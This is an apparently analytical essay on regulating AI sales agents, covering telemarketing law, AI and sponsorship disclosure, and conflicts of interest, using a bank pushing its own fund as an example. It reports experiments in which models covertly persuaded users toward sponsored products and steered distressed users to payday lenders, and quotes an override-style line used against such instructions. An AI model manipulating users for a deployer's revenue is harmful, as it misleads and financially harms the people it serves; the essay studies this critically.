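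The rule will not take effect even then. The FCC circulated a draft order to replace it (FCC-CIRC 2609-05) on 9 September and released the final order on 1 October. The law firm Wiley describes the final order in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. Since 25 November, a company may treat "stop" in reply to an informational message as applying only to that category of message. "Stop" in reply to a sales message revokes consent to all automated marketing from that company. A customer who says "stop" when the bank's agent calls about the fund therefore also opts out of its automated calls about mortgages, but can still get fraud alerts.

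Another change helps callers more. They used to have to honour a refusal made in any reasonable way, but they may now name one accepted method if they disclose it clearly. That method can be a spoken or key-press menu during the call, set words such as "stop" in reply to a text, or a website or phone number. In the draft, the FCC accepted businesses' complaint that staff had to process free-form refusals by hand.

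That is a poor excuse for a company that uses an AI agent, because software that can follow "I'm 62 and retiring in three years" can also follow "please don't ring me again". The order keeps an older rule that sales calls in an artificial voice must offer an automated way to opt out during the call, and the sensible reading is that telling the agent to stop should be enough. Callers still have up to ten business days to comply. The FCC is asking whether to cut this to seven, with final comments due on 28 December. Even seven days is longer than necessary, since software could update a list in seconds.

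### What an unlawful campaign costs

A person who receives an artificial-voice call without consent can sue for $500, or for their actual loss if it is greater. A court may triple the award if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. For the bank's campaign the sums are

100,000 calls × $500 = $50 million

100,000 calls × $1,500 = $150 million.

No claimant has to prove a loss, and lawyers can combine thousands of claims in one class action.

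The bank could gain much less than that. If one call in a thousand wins a customer who puts $100,000 into the 1.2% fund, the bank gets 100 customers, who pay about $120,000 in fees in the first year. If they all stay for twenty years and the fund earns 5% a year before fees, they pay about $3.5 million in total. Even then, the campaign loses money on average if the chance of paying the lower sum exceeds 7%. This is a serious deterrent for a company with assets and a known address.

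Two proposed class actions filed in November 2026 allege that sales calls for Allstate insurance used artificial or prerecorded voices without consent (Levine, 2026, *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls*). A third accuses a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of seeking clients through AI-generated telemarketing (Law360, *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*). These are only allegations so far.

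Some callers have tried to escape the consent requirement, which also suggests that it restrains them. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) quotes the agency's only Democratic commissioner, who predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that there were "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

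Callers' compliance is much harder to measure. Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or 13 each, but that total includes school-closure notices and pharmacy reminders. The FCC gets more complaints about unwanted calls than about anything else, roughly 135,000 in 2023. The FTC, which runs the registry, counted more than 250 million listed numbers in 2024 and reported that complaints had fallen by more than half since 2021. However, people report only a tiny fraction of unwanted calls, so complaints may have fallen partly because people have stopped bothering to report them.

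Some of the robocall traffic may also have moved to text messages. The Congressional Research Service credits call signing with a decline of about 11% in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022. Automated texts, which have no equivalent system, rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. Texting surely grew for other reasons too, but sellers blocked from one channel have good reason to try another.

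Government fines have little effect on the worst offenders. Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023, and many illegal callers are abroad or untraceable. Private damages are a much more credible threat to the bank.

### The British rules

Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 require prior consent for marketing by automated calling systems, which they define partly by the use of sounds that are "not live speech". That wording seems to cover synthetic voices without a ruling from a regulator. Companies may make live marketing calls to people who have neither objected nor joined the Telephone Preference Service, the British do-not-call list. Marketing emails and texts to individuals need consent, except that a company may write to its own customers about similar products if it offers an easy way to refuse, both when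 it collects their details and in every message.

Pensions have had a stricter rule since January 2019. Only an FCA-authorised firm, or the people who run a pension scheme, may make an unsolicited marketing call to someone about a pension. Even they need either the person's consent or an existing client relationship in which the person would expect such calls. The ban also covers calls offering to review a pension or move money out of one. If the $100,000 were in a British customer's pension, a bank with no connection to the customer could not call to suggest its 1.2% fund, whether the caller was a human or an AI agent. People can also apply the rule themselves by hanging up, because they know that a stranger who calls about their pension is almost certainly breaking the law.

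Nobody in Britain can claim a fixed sum for each unlawful call, so deterrence depends mainly on the data-protection regulator. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Selling inside a chat

Rules on phone calls carry over well to AI agents that make them. They apply however capable the caller is, and phone records show who called whom and when. But the rules do little to limit a bank that can reach its customers through a popular app instead.

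A customer might open the app to ask about an overdraft fee, and the agent might explain the fee and then mention how well the bank's fund has been doing. The TCPA and the registry don't apply, because the bank has not called anyone. The FCC's proposal on AI disclosure would not have applied either. Perkins Coie's *FCC Proposes New Rules AI Generated Content Calls and Texts* notes that the proposal covered only outbound calls and left out AI that answers calls from customers.

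Models can interrupt users in this way. In one of Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiments, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 94% of trials, although the user had not asked for one.

The agent might also send a notification three days later: "Still thinking about that fund?" American telephone law probably doesn't cover a message that stays inside an app. British law may well cover it, because its rules on "electronic mail" apply to stored messages generally, and the regulator applies them to direct messages on social media.

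The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule suggests how to treat a pitch in a conversation that the customer began. If a seller completes one transaction and then offers something else in the same call, which the rule calls "upselling", the seller must promptly make clear that it is now selling something else, even if the customer placed the call. The rule covers only telephone sales, and the FTC has no authority over banks, but the principle would suit an app.

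The UK's Financial Promotion Order 2005 comes closer. It treats an investment pitch during a call or "other interactive dialogue" as solicited only if it was clear at the outset that the conversation would cover that kind of investment. Accepting standard terms does not by itself count as asking for a pitch. By this test, the customer with the overdraft did not solicit the pitch for the fund. However, a typed chat may fall outside this test, because the order treats a system that keeps a record for the customer as a sign that a message is more like a letter. FCA rules also let authorised firms make unsolicited pitches for many ordinary funds.

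A limit on AI agents could borrow the order's test and bar an agent from raising a sponsored product unless the user has asked about that kind of product or has separately agreed to hear offers. The bank's own fund would count as sponsored, because the operator earns money from its sale. The drafters would have to define several terms that take little effort to define in telephone law.

| In telephone law | What a limit on chats would have to define |
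|---|---|
| An unsolicited call | How closely a product must match what the user asked about |
| Prior consent | What counts as agreeing to hear offers, and when that agreement expires |
| Calling hours | When notifications may arrive, and how many the agent may send |
| Opt-out | Whether a refusal covers one chat, every chat, or all of the operator's agents |
| Damages for each call | Whether the unit is a mention, a conversation or a user |

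The hardest part to define is how closely the product must match the customer's question. Someone who asks what to do with $100,000 has invited suggestions about investments, and the duties about recommendations can then apply, but someone who asks about an overdraft has not invited them. If the rule said "financial products", the agent could bring up the fund in both conversations. If the rule required the customer to name the fund, the agent would be useless to the person with $100,000. "Kind of investment" is a reasonable compromise, and a regulator could check compliance by asking the agent a few hundred questions about overdrafts and counting how often it mentioned the fund.

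What counts as one violation matters nearly as much. If the penalty were $500 for each unprompted mention of a fund, an agent that made one such mention in each of a million conversations would cost its deployer $500 million, which is more than most legislatures would want to impose for that offense. Counting affected users instead of mentions, or setting a lower sum, would keep the threat of a penalty believable.

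The best argument against any such limit is that people sometimes benefit from suggestions they didn't ask for. A customer who keeps $100,000 in an account that pays no interest might be glad to hear about it. Under the limit, the agent could still point out that the money earns nothing and ask whether the customer wants to look at alternatives. It would need to keep a record of the answer, or it could ask again the next time the customer opened the app.

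## Telling people that they face a machine and that it is paid to sell

A customer who agrees to hear about investments may still not know what is speaking, who profits from the answer or what the speaker is trying to do. The bank could cover each of these with a separate disclosure:

- Identity: "I'm an AI, not a person."
- Sponsorship: "The bank earns money if you choose this fund."
- Intent: "The bank has instructed me to persuade you to choose this fund."

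Lawmakers have recently focused mainly on disclosing that the agent is a machine, which is probably the least useful of these disclosures to someone choosing a fund. Disclosing that the agent is trying to sell looks more promising, but the law rarely requires it, and the best evidence for it comes from an experiment about politics.

### Saying that the speaker is an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. A bank counts as a provider if it builds an agent, or has one built, and runs it under its own name. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

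The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply with the AI Act, though they are not binding. The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that the speaker is an AI. The Commission reads this exception so narrowly that a retail bank could hardly use it, because some of the customers who open the chat will be elderly or know little about AI. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the agent an "assistant". One prominent notice at the start will usually do, but the Commission expects financial advice to need periodic reminders. For voice calls, it also suggests a reminder when the AI's role changes, as it does when an agent moves from explaining an overdraft fee to recommending a fund.

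The guidelines also require an AI agent to disclose on whose behalf it acts, but they do not require it to disclose the commercial motive. An agent can comply by introducing itself as "an AI acting for the bank" without mentioning that the bank earns far more from one fund than from the other.

American states disagree about what should trigger the duty to disclose. Suppose the bank calls its agent Emma and gives it a photograph of a smiling woman. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, the bank breaks the law only if it intends to mislead people about Emma being a machine in order to deceive them about what Emma tells them and so win a sale. Clear disclosure is a complete defence. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that a bill to amend this law passed the state Assembly 77 to 2 but stalled in committee in August 2025.

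Maine's test is easier to enforce because it doesn't depend on what the bank intended. Under the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025), it is enough that Emma may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing that they are dealing with a human. In Utah, a seller must disclose the AI if the consumer asks, unless it has already done so clearly, according to DLA Piper (2026). Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* adds that Utah requires a prominent disclosure, even if the consumer doesn't ask, in higher-risk dealings with regulated occupations, including financial services. Even where no state law mentions bots, an attorney general might treat an undisclosed bot as an unfair or deceptive practice, though Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) questions the merits of such claims.

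### Saying who profits

The rules on identifying advertisements are older and broader. EU law bans search results that hide paid placement. The FTC's 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements treats an advertisement as deceptive if it misleads people about whether it is one, even if its claims about the product are true. These rules matter most for general-purpose assistants, whose users could easily mistake a paid recommendation for an independent one. They do less for the bank's customers, who already know that the bank sells its own products but probably don't know how much more it earns from one fund than from the other.

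The law on financial advisers comes closer to requiring that customers be told the adviser is paid to sell. Since 2020, American brokers and investment advisers have had to give ordinary customers a short relationship summary called Form CRS. It runs to two pages, or four for a firm that is both broker and adviser. A broker must include the words "the way we make money creates some conflicts with your interests" and give examples, including the firm's own products if it sells any. Regulation Best Interest separately requires brokers to disclose the important facts about a conflict in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation.

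A form that the customer received when opening the account, perhaps years ago, is weak protection when an agent recommends a fund now. An AI agent could do much better by calculating what the bank would earn from each fund on this customer's money and telling the customer. Form CRS also lists questions for customers to ask, including how the firm's conflicts might affect them. A regulator could ask the bank's agent those questions a thousand times and read the answers, which nobody could do with a human broker.

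### Saying that the agent is trying to persuade

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule already requires callers to say promptly that they are calling to sell something, and EU consumer law has a similar requirement for calls from traders. EU law on unfair commercial practices also forbids traders to hide their commercial intent where the context doesn't make it apparent.

All these rules require a seller to disclose that it is selling, but not its methods or what it told its staff to push. A duty to disclose these things would be hard to define for human staff, because sales managers convey much of what they want through meetings and bonus schemes. But the deployer of an AI agent usually has the instructions in writing and could show them to the customer on screen.

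### How disclosure backfired with human advisers

Psychologists have found that an honest disclosure can leave the customer worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of the coins in several jars, which they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could study the jars closely, advised them. When the researchers paid advisers for accurate guesses, the average suggestion was about $16.50. When they paid advisers more for higher guesses without telling the guessers, it rose to about $20.20. When they told the guessers about this incentive, it rose to about $24.20.

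Disclosure did make the guessers more sceptical, and they guessed about $6 below the advice rather than about $3.35 below it. But the advice had gone up by $4, so their guesses were still higher, at about $18.10 rather than $16.80. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because misleading people felt more acceptable once they had been warned.

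A disclosure can relieve the guilt of the people who write a language model's instructions, even though the model itself has no guilt to relieve. A product manager, for example, could easily set the agent a tougher sales target once the lawyers had approved the disclosure.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which people chose between two lotteries after an adviser recommended the worse one. Those who learned that the adviser would gain from the recommendation trusted it less, yet they were more likely to follow it. Turning it down would have looked like an accusation of dishonesty, and some people felt obliged to help the adviser get the reward.

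The researchers found four changes that eased the pressure:

- Someone other than the adviser made the disclosure.
- The adviser and the person advised did not both know that the other was aware of it.
- The person advised could change their mind later.
- The person advised could decide in private.

An AI agent will probably create less of this pressure, since a customer can close an app without offending anyone. But a bank could bring some of it back by giving the agent a human name and having it say how hard it has worked on the customer's plan, because people may not treat such an agent as just a machine.

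### Labelling sponsored books

The closest evidence on AI agents that sell comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 American eBook readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. A computer randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

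- Search was an ordinary results page with the sponsored books at the top and no labels.
- Chat placement used an AI agent that showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- Active persuasion used an agent with instructions to push the sponsored books hard and never mention the sponsorship.
- Labelled persuasion pushed just as hard, but participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and every sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
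- Concealed persuasion used an agent with instructions to persuade subtly enough that nobody would notice.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 in cash. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
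| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books they named as favoured that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed nothing count as zero.

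Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference, but the instruction to persuade had a very large effect with all five models tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A rule aimed only at sponsored placement would therefore miss most of the effect.

The warning and labels together lowered sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the data fit anything from a drop of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the result does not rule out an effect of the labels. Salvi and colleagues ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, as separate studies, so the two groups of recruits may have differed by chance.

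Six in ten people in the labelled version still reported no bias. The researchers suspect that participants saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the agent's enthusiasm. The label also left the sales talk unchanged, except that the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. There was no sign of the extra exaggeration that Cain and colleagues saw in human advisers, but this was a weak test for it because the models were instructed to push hard with or without the label.

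The labelled hard sell also moved more people than the concealed soft sell (55.5% compared with 40.7%). If a regulator required only labels, a deployer could comply and still steer customers more effectively than a competitor using a concealed soft sell. The competitor would be much harder to catch, however, since customers in the concealed version scored only 9.5% on detection.

The cash test is harder to interpret. People who had heard a sales pitch kept their books about as often as everyone else, and Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that they were genuinely convinced. That seems fair for novels. But the computer chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. The test therefore could not show whether persuasion leads people to keep something that is bad for them. A customer with the 1.2% fund could feel just as satisfied for twenty years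 without ever seeing what the index fund would have paid.

After the reveal, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions. In the active version, that is a net loss of about one in seven of the people who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. If the labels had already given them the information, the reveal should have changed fewer minds. This poses a difficulty for American adviser law, which relies heavily on informed consent, because some of these participants had a disclosure in front of them throughout and still reconsidered when someone explained it properly.

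The participants knew they were in an experiment, and they bought cheap books in a single session of about eleven minutes. Customers with $100,000 at stake might read a warning more carefully, but they might also rely more on the agent, because a fund is much harder to judge than a novel.

### Showing people the instructions

Disclosure had a much larger effect in a UK experiment run in the last week of July 2026. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, such as a flat tax rate. The chatbot's instructions were the same for everyone, and it had no information about what each participant had been shown. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a permanent banner with the official EU label for AI-generated content. The last group saw the same label with a warning that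 the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The warning also disclosed the position the chatbot would argue for, its methods, and its instruction to hide its aim. The card quoted the instructions directly, and participants had to stay on it for at least ten seconds.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure, by 13.1 points with the identity label, and by 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The researchers could rule out an effect of the identity label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The intent disclosure appeared to weaken persuasion on all 60 policies.

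The identity label most likely failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group recognised the chatbot as an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one. Inattention can't explain the failure, since 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it. In a text chat with a bank, an identity disclosure mainly protects the minority who would otherwise be fooled. It should matter more on the telephone, where a good synthetic voice can pass for a human one.

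People who saw the intent disclosure found the methods of the campaign that used the chatbot less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for the campaign. A bank that volunteered such a disclosure could expect a similar reaction, so few deployers are likely to offer one unless the law requires their competitors to do the same. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's law on political advertising, which makes advertisers name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the audience. They also want any duty to disclose intent to be binding and open to audit, because a deployer could misreport its purpose.

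### Whether the two experiments disagree

Participants in both studies received a warning, but the warnings differed, which may explain why the results look contradictory. The bookshop warning was about products, whereas the British one told people what the chatbot would try to do to them, how it would do it and that it would not disclose this. The British warning also came with a compulsory ten-second pause and a banner that repeated the point throughout the chat.

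The setting may matter as much as the wording. People tend to resent a hidden attempt to change their politics, but they tend to expect a shop to sell them things. Many of the British participants also already had some view of the policy to defend, while someone browsing for a novel may have no firm preference.

The numbers are also less far apart than they seem. The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of that size in the bookshop would have been about

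0.25 × √(0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. A drop of 12 points lies inside the range that the bookshop data allow. The bookshop experiment was too small to show that its warning worked any worse than the British one.

A fair test would compare every kind of disclosure in the same purchase. Researchers would randomly assign customers to see no disclosure, an identity label, a sponsorship label, an intent disclosure, or both a sponsorship label and an intent disclosure, and would use the same agent throughout. One choice should be clearly better than the other. For example, participants could invest real money in one of two funds that differ only in their fees, so that the cost of choosing the more expensive fund is known. Some participants should return for several sessions, because people may stop noticing a warning that worked the first time. Participants should also be free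 to leave the chat, since much of a warning's benefit may come from persuading people not to start.

The groups would have to be larger than the 400 or so in each version of the bookshop. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5.7-point drop at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × 0.58 × 0.42 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.057² ≈ 1,200 people.

Five groups would make 6,000 participants, which is well within the means of a financial regulator or a large bank.

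### What the bank's agent should disclose, and when

Until someone runs that test, the bank has to choose its wording based on partial evidence. It could reasonably spread the disclosures over the conversation, so that each appears when the customer can use it.

| Moment | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| The chat opens | "You're talking to an AI run by the bank." |
| The agent turns to investments | "This AI is now recommending investments. The bank makes money from some of them." |
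| A fund appears | "On $100,000, the bank would collect about $1,200 in the first year from its own fund and nothing from the index fund." |
| The customer is about to invest | "You don't have to decide in this chat. Here are both funds and their fees." |

The amounts matter more than the word "sponsored". A statement that the bank "may receive compensation" is true of nearly every financial product, so it doesn't help the customer choose between these two. The last message is based on Sah and colleagues' finding that people resist advice more easily when they can decide in private.

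The app should display these lines as fixed text rather than let the model phrase them, because a model can present sponsorship as a mark of quality. Fixed text also partly separates the warning from the adviser, though the bank controls both. The agent must still answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is an AI or what the bank earns. On a voice call, the agent would have to speak the lines, and the bank should make sure it says them word for word.

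Intent is the hardest to word because the statement has to be true. If the bank has instructed its agent to favour the house fund, an honest disclosure would read: "The bank has told this AI to recommend its own fund where possible." A compliance department would reject that sentence because it comes close to admitting a breach of the best-interest duty. The strongest argument for requiring the disclosure is that the bank's easiest way to avoid it is to delete the instruction. If the bank trained the agent by rewarding sales, there may be no instruction to quote, and the disclosure should describe the training: "We trained this AI partly on which conversations led customers to invest."

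The bank also needs a way to find out whether any of this works. It cannot lawfully withhold a disclosure that the law requires, but it can randomly vary the wording and timing above the legal minimum, and it can run the full comparison with volunteers and play money. Asking customers whether they remember the notice would prove very little, given how many remembered the British identity label without its changing their minds. Several patterns should worry the bank or its regulator:

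- Customers who see the full disclosure choose the 1.2% fund as often as those who see the minimum.
- The agent recommends the house fund more often after the disclosures go live, as Cain and colleagues' advisers might have done.
- Customers accept the fund in the chat much more often than when they decide later on their own, which would suggest pressure.
- The disclosure works on a customer's first visit and has stopped working by the fifth.
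- Customers who chose the house fund want to switch when someone from the bank calls a week later and explains the fees again.

The follow-up call is the most informative of these checks because it repeats the bookshop's reveal with real money at stake. It is also cheap enough to run every month on a few hundred customers, as long as the caller earns nothing from the answer.

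## Removing or limiting the conflict of interest

Telling the customer that the bank earns $1,200 a year from its own fund leaves the bank earning it, which is one reason disclosure alone disappoints. Lawmakers can also act on the motive itself. They have four ways of doing so, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Mitigating a conflict means weakening its pull on whoever makes the recommendation, for instance by paying staff the same bonus for every fund.
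- Neutralising a conflict lets the firm keep earning more from one product but requires it to make sure that the extra money doesn't change the recommendation.
- Banning the payment stops the money from reaching the adviser at all.
- Imposing loyalty makes the firm answer for advice that serves itself at the customer's expense, whatever form its gain takes.

### Mitigation when there is no salesperson

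Regulation Best Interest requires American brokers to have written procedures that identify every conflict attached to a recommendation and at least disclose it. Brokers must mitigate a conflict if it gives an employee a reason to put their own interests or the firm's ahead of the customer's. They must abolish sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period. A firm that offers only a narrow range of products, such as its own funds, must also prevent that limit from leading to recommendations that put the firm first.

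The mitigation duty covers incentives that act on "a natural person", which an AI agent isn't. If the bank's broker replaced its sales staff with an agent, no salesperson would have a bonus at stake, and the remaining conflict would be the firm's. The rule requires only disclosure for most firm-level conflicts, so the customer would still be covered by the general best-interest duty but would lose the more specific protection. A regulator could argue that the relevant natural person is the product manager who writes the agent's instructions and may well have a sales target, but amending the rule to cover software would be simpler.

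### Where the conflict sits in software

Suppose the bank's agent gives each fund a score and recommends whichever scores higher:

score = fit + *w* × the bank's yearly revenue in thousands of dollars.

Fit measures how well the fund suits the customer, from 0 to 1. The weight *w* sets how much the bank's revenue counts. The index fund has a fit of 0.80 and the house fund 0.70. For this example only, the bank collects the fee on both funds, so it earns $200 a year from the index fund and $1,200 from the house fund.

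| Weight *w* | Index fund's score | House fund's score | The agent recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Index fund |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.76 | Index fund |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Either (a tie) |
| 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.88 | House fund |

The house fund trails by 0.10 on fit and brings in an extra thousand dollars, so the ranking flips once the weight passes 0.1.

Smaller weights can also do harm. At a weight of 0.05, the agent still recommends the index fund to this customer. But for a customer with $300,000, the bank would earn $600 from the index fund and $3,600 from the house fund. The funds would then score 0.83 and 0.88, so the agent would recommend the house fund. An inspector who tested the agent only on customers with modest savings would miss the problem.

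The weight *w* plays the same role as a salesperson's bonus. A bank that scraps the bonus makes its staff care less about which fund they sell, though perhaps not much less if managers still praise the people who sell the house fund. The equivalent reform for an AI agent is to lower *w*. The bank can set it to exactly zero, whereas no employer can completely remove a person's incentive to favour one fund. Staff notice when a bonus stops, but an agent that learned to favour the house fund when *w* was high will keep favouring it until someone retrains the agent.

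Most agents built on language models have no line of code where anybody could read the weight. Suppose the bank trains its agent on past conversations and rewards each one by the revenue that followed. If 30% of customers accept a recommendation of the index fund and only 10% accept the house fund, the average rewards are

index fund: 0.30 × $200 = $60

house fund: 0.10 × $1,200 = $120.

Training then pushes the agent towards the house fund, although customers are three times as likely to accept the index fund. If the bank rewarded every sale equally, training would favour the index fund in this case, but it would also favour selling either fund over advising the customer to pay off a credit card first.

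Companies' usual tests will not reveal such a weight. Many run A/B tests, which show two versions of a service to different customers and compare the sales. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way of auditing AI travel agents, points out that steering someone to a poor match with a high commission can raise bookings just as a better match would. It also criticises internal rules, such as not mentioning high-commission products first, because outsiders can't check them and they may stop working unnoticed when the model changes.

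Robo-advisers had conflicts of interest before they had chat interfaces. *Agentic AI* (2026) lists some of their sources of income besides fees, including affiliated funds and programmes that hold customers' uninvested cash at below-market interest. In 2022 three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million over such a programme, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Their robo-adviser charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a higher rate than it paid clients. The conflict was part of the portfolio's design and didn't depend on a salesperson. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with lower returns for the same risk.

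### The SEC's attempt to neutralise

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of this kind. It would have applied when brokers and investment advisers used technology that predicts, guides or directs investment behaviour in their dealings with investors. A firm would have had to:

1. evaluate the technology, partly by testing it, to find out whether it took the firm's own interest into account;
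2. decide whether this put the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests;
3. if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

With a weight of 0.15 on revenue, the bank's agent would have failed at the second step. The bank could have eliminated the conflict by removing revenue from the formula, or neutralised it by using revenue only to choose between funds that suited the customer equally well, so that the bank never gained at the customer's expense. Disclosing the weight would not have been enough. This was the proposal's main break with American tradition, under which informed investors can usually accept a conflict.

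The securities industry objected strongly, as did two of the five commissioners. The definition of technology was so wide that it could have included spreadsheets and simple calculators. The rule covered almost any interaction with an investor, not just recommendations, and it counted any consideration of the firm's interest as a conflict, however slight. Critics thought existing duties already dealt with the serious cases and that firms would abandon useful tools instead of documenting them all. Firms also doubted that anyone could test a complex model well enough to certify it. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down a different SEC rule that relied partly on the same section of the advisers' statute. That decision made a broad version of the technology rule even riskier.

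The SEC withdrew the proposal as of 17 June 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and would need to issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The SEC withdrew about a dozen unrelated proposals in the same notice, so the decision looks more like a new administration dropping its predecessor's unfinished rules than a considered judgment about AI. *Agentic AI* attributes the withdrawal to industry opposition and notes that the older fiduciary framework remains in force.

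The critics were right that the rule was too broad. Their doubt about testing is a weaker objection, at least for advice to ordinary customers. If a bank cannot tell whether its agent recommends the bank's own fund because it earns the bank more, it cannot credibly promise to put customers first, which Regulation Best Interest already requires. A rule covering only interests that change personalised recommendations would have kept most of the benefit.

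### Telling the agent to ignore the money

A bank could try to neutralise the conflict without a rule requiring it, most simply by adding a line to the agent's instructions telling it to consider only the customer. Wu and colleagues tried this with the flight-booking agents described earlier, whose instructions also mentioned sponsors. Many models became more favourable to the customer, though often not completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended sponsored flights more often under almost every instruction about whose interests to serve, in many cases more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking became much more favourable to the customer under every version of the instruction, including the one that told it to serve only the company. A deployer therefore can't assume that such a line works without testing it on its own model.

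The researchers also estimated the weights implied by the models' choices, using a formula much like the bank's:

value to the agent = *β* × value to the user + *γ* × value to the company.

The analysis included a starting preference for the sponsored flight, which was high in most models. The models generally responded more to the user's wealth than to the commission. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poor. Some of this difference is defensible because an extra $700 hurts a rich traveller less, but being rich doesn't mean the traveller has agreed to pay double.

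*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reran the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. For one of the OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, it varied the commission and the traveller's wealth separately. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. Capping commissions would have done almost nothing to this model's advice, because the model seems to have reacted to the presence of a sponsor rather than the size of the payment. A cap might still work indirectly, by giving the deployer less reason to mention sponsors in the instructions.

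The rerun also tested what travellers could do for themselves by adding a sentence to their request.

| What the traveller added | Sponsored picks, ten downloadable models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
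| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The absolute rates depend on which model grades the answers. The starting rate for the downloadable models rose from 47% to as much as 71% when a different model graded the same replies, but requesting a table reduced it to 2% or less with every grader.

Asking the model to be independent worked worst. The best request gave it a criterion that left little room for favouritism. For the bank's two funds, which carry similar risk, "the cheaper one" would also be a good criterion, though it would be a poor one for choosing between a pension and paying off a mortgage. Maier and colleagues see teaching people to make such requests as the most promising remedy, but the customers who most need protection probably won't know to ask for a comparison table. The bank could build the table into its app, so that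 every customer sees both funds and their fees before the agent recommends anything.

Nobody has shown that these requests help when the sponsored product is harmful, because the researchers tested them only on flights. In another part of the rerun, users described financial distress to agents instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive short-term loans. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that a distressed borrower is in no position to compare offers, which leaves the model's safety training as the only defence. A ban on paying for such referrals would be another defence.

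In the experiments covered by Leff's post, *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, AI agents favoured sponsored flights after being told to prioritise them. One reader mocked this finding as obvious, and the experiments do not show that any chatbot on the market steers its users this way. However, the instruction was only a suggestion, and a broker's employee who received a similar one about funds would have a legal duty to resist it.

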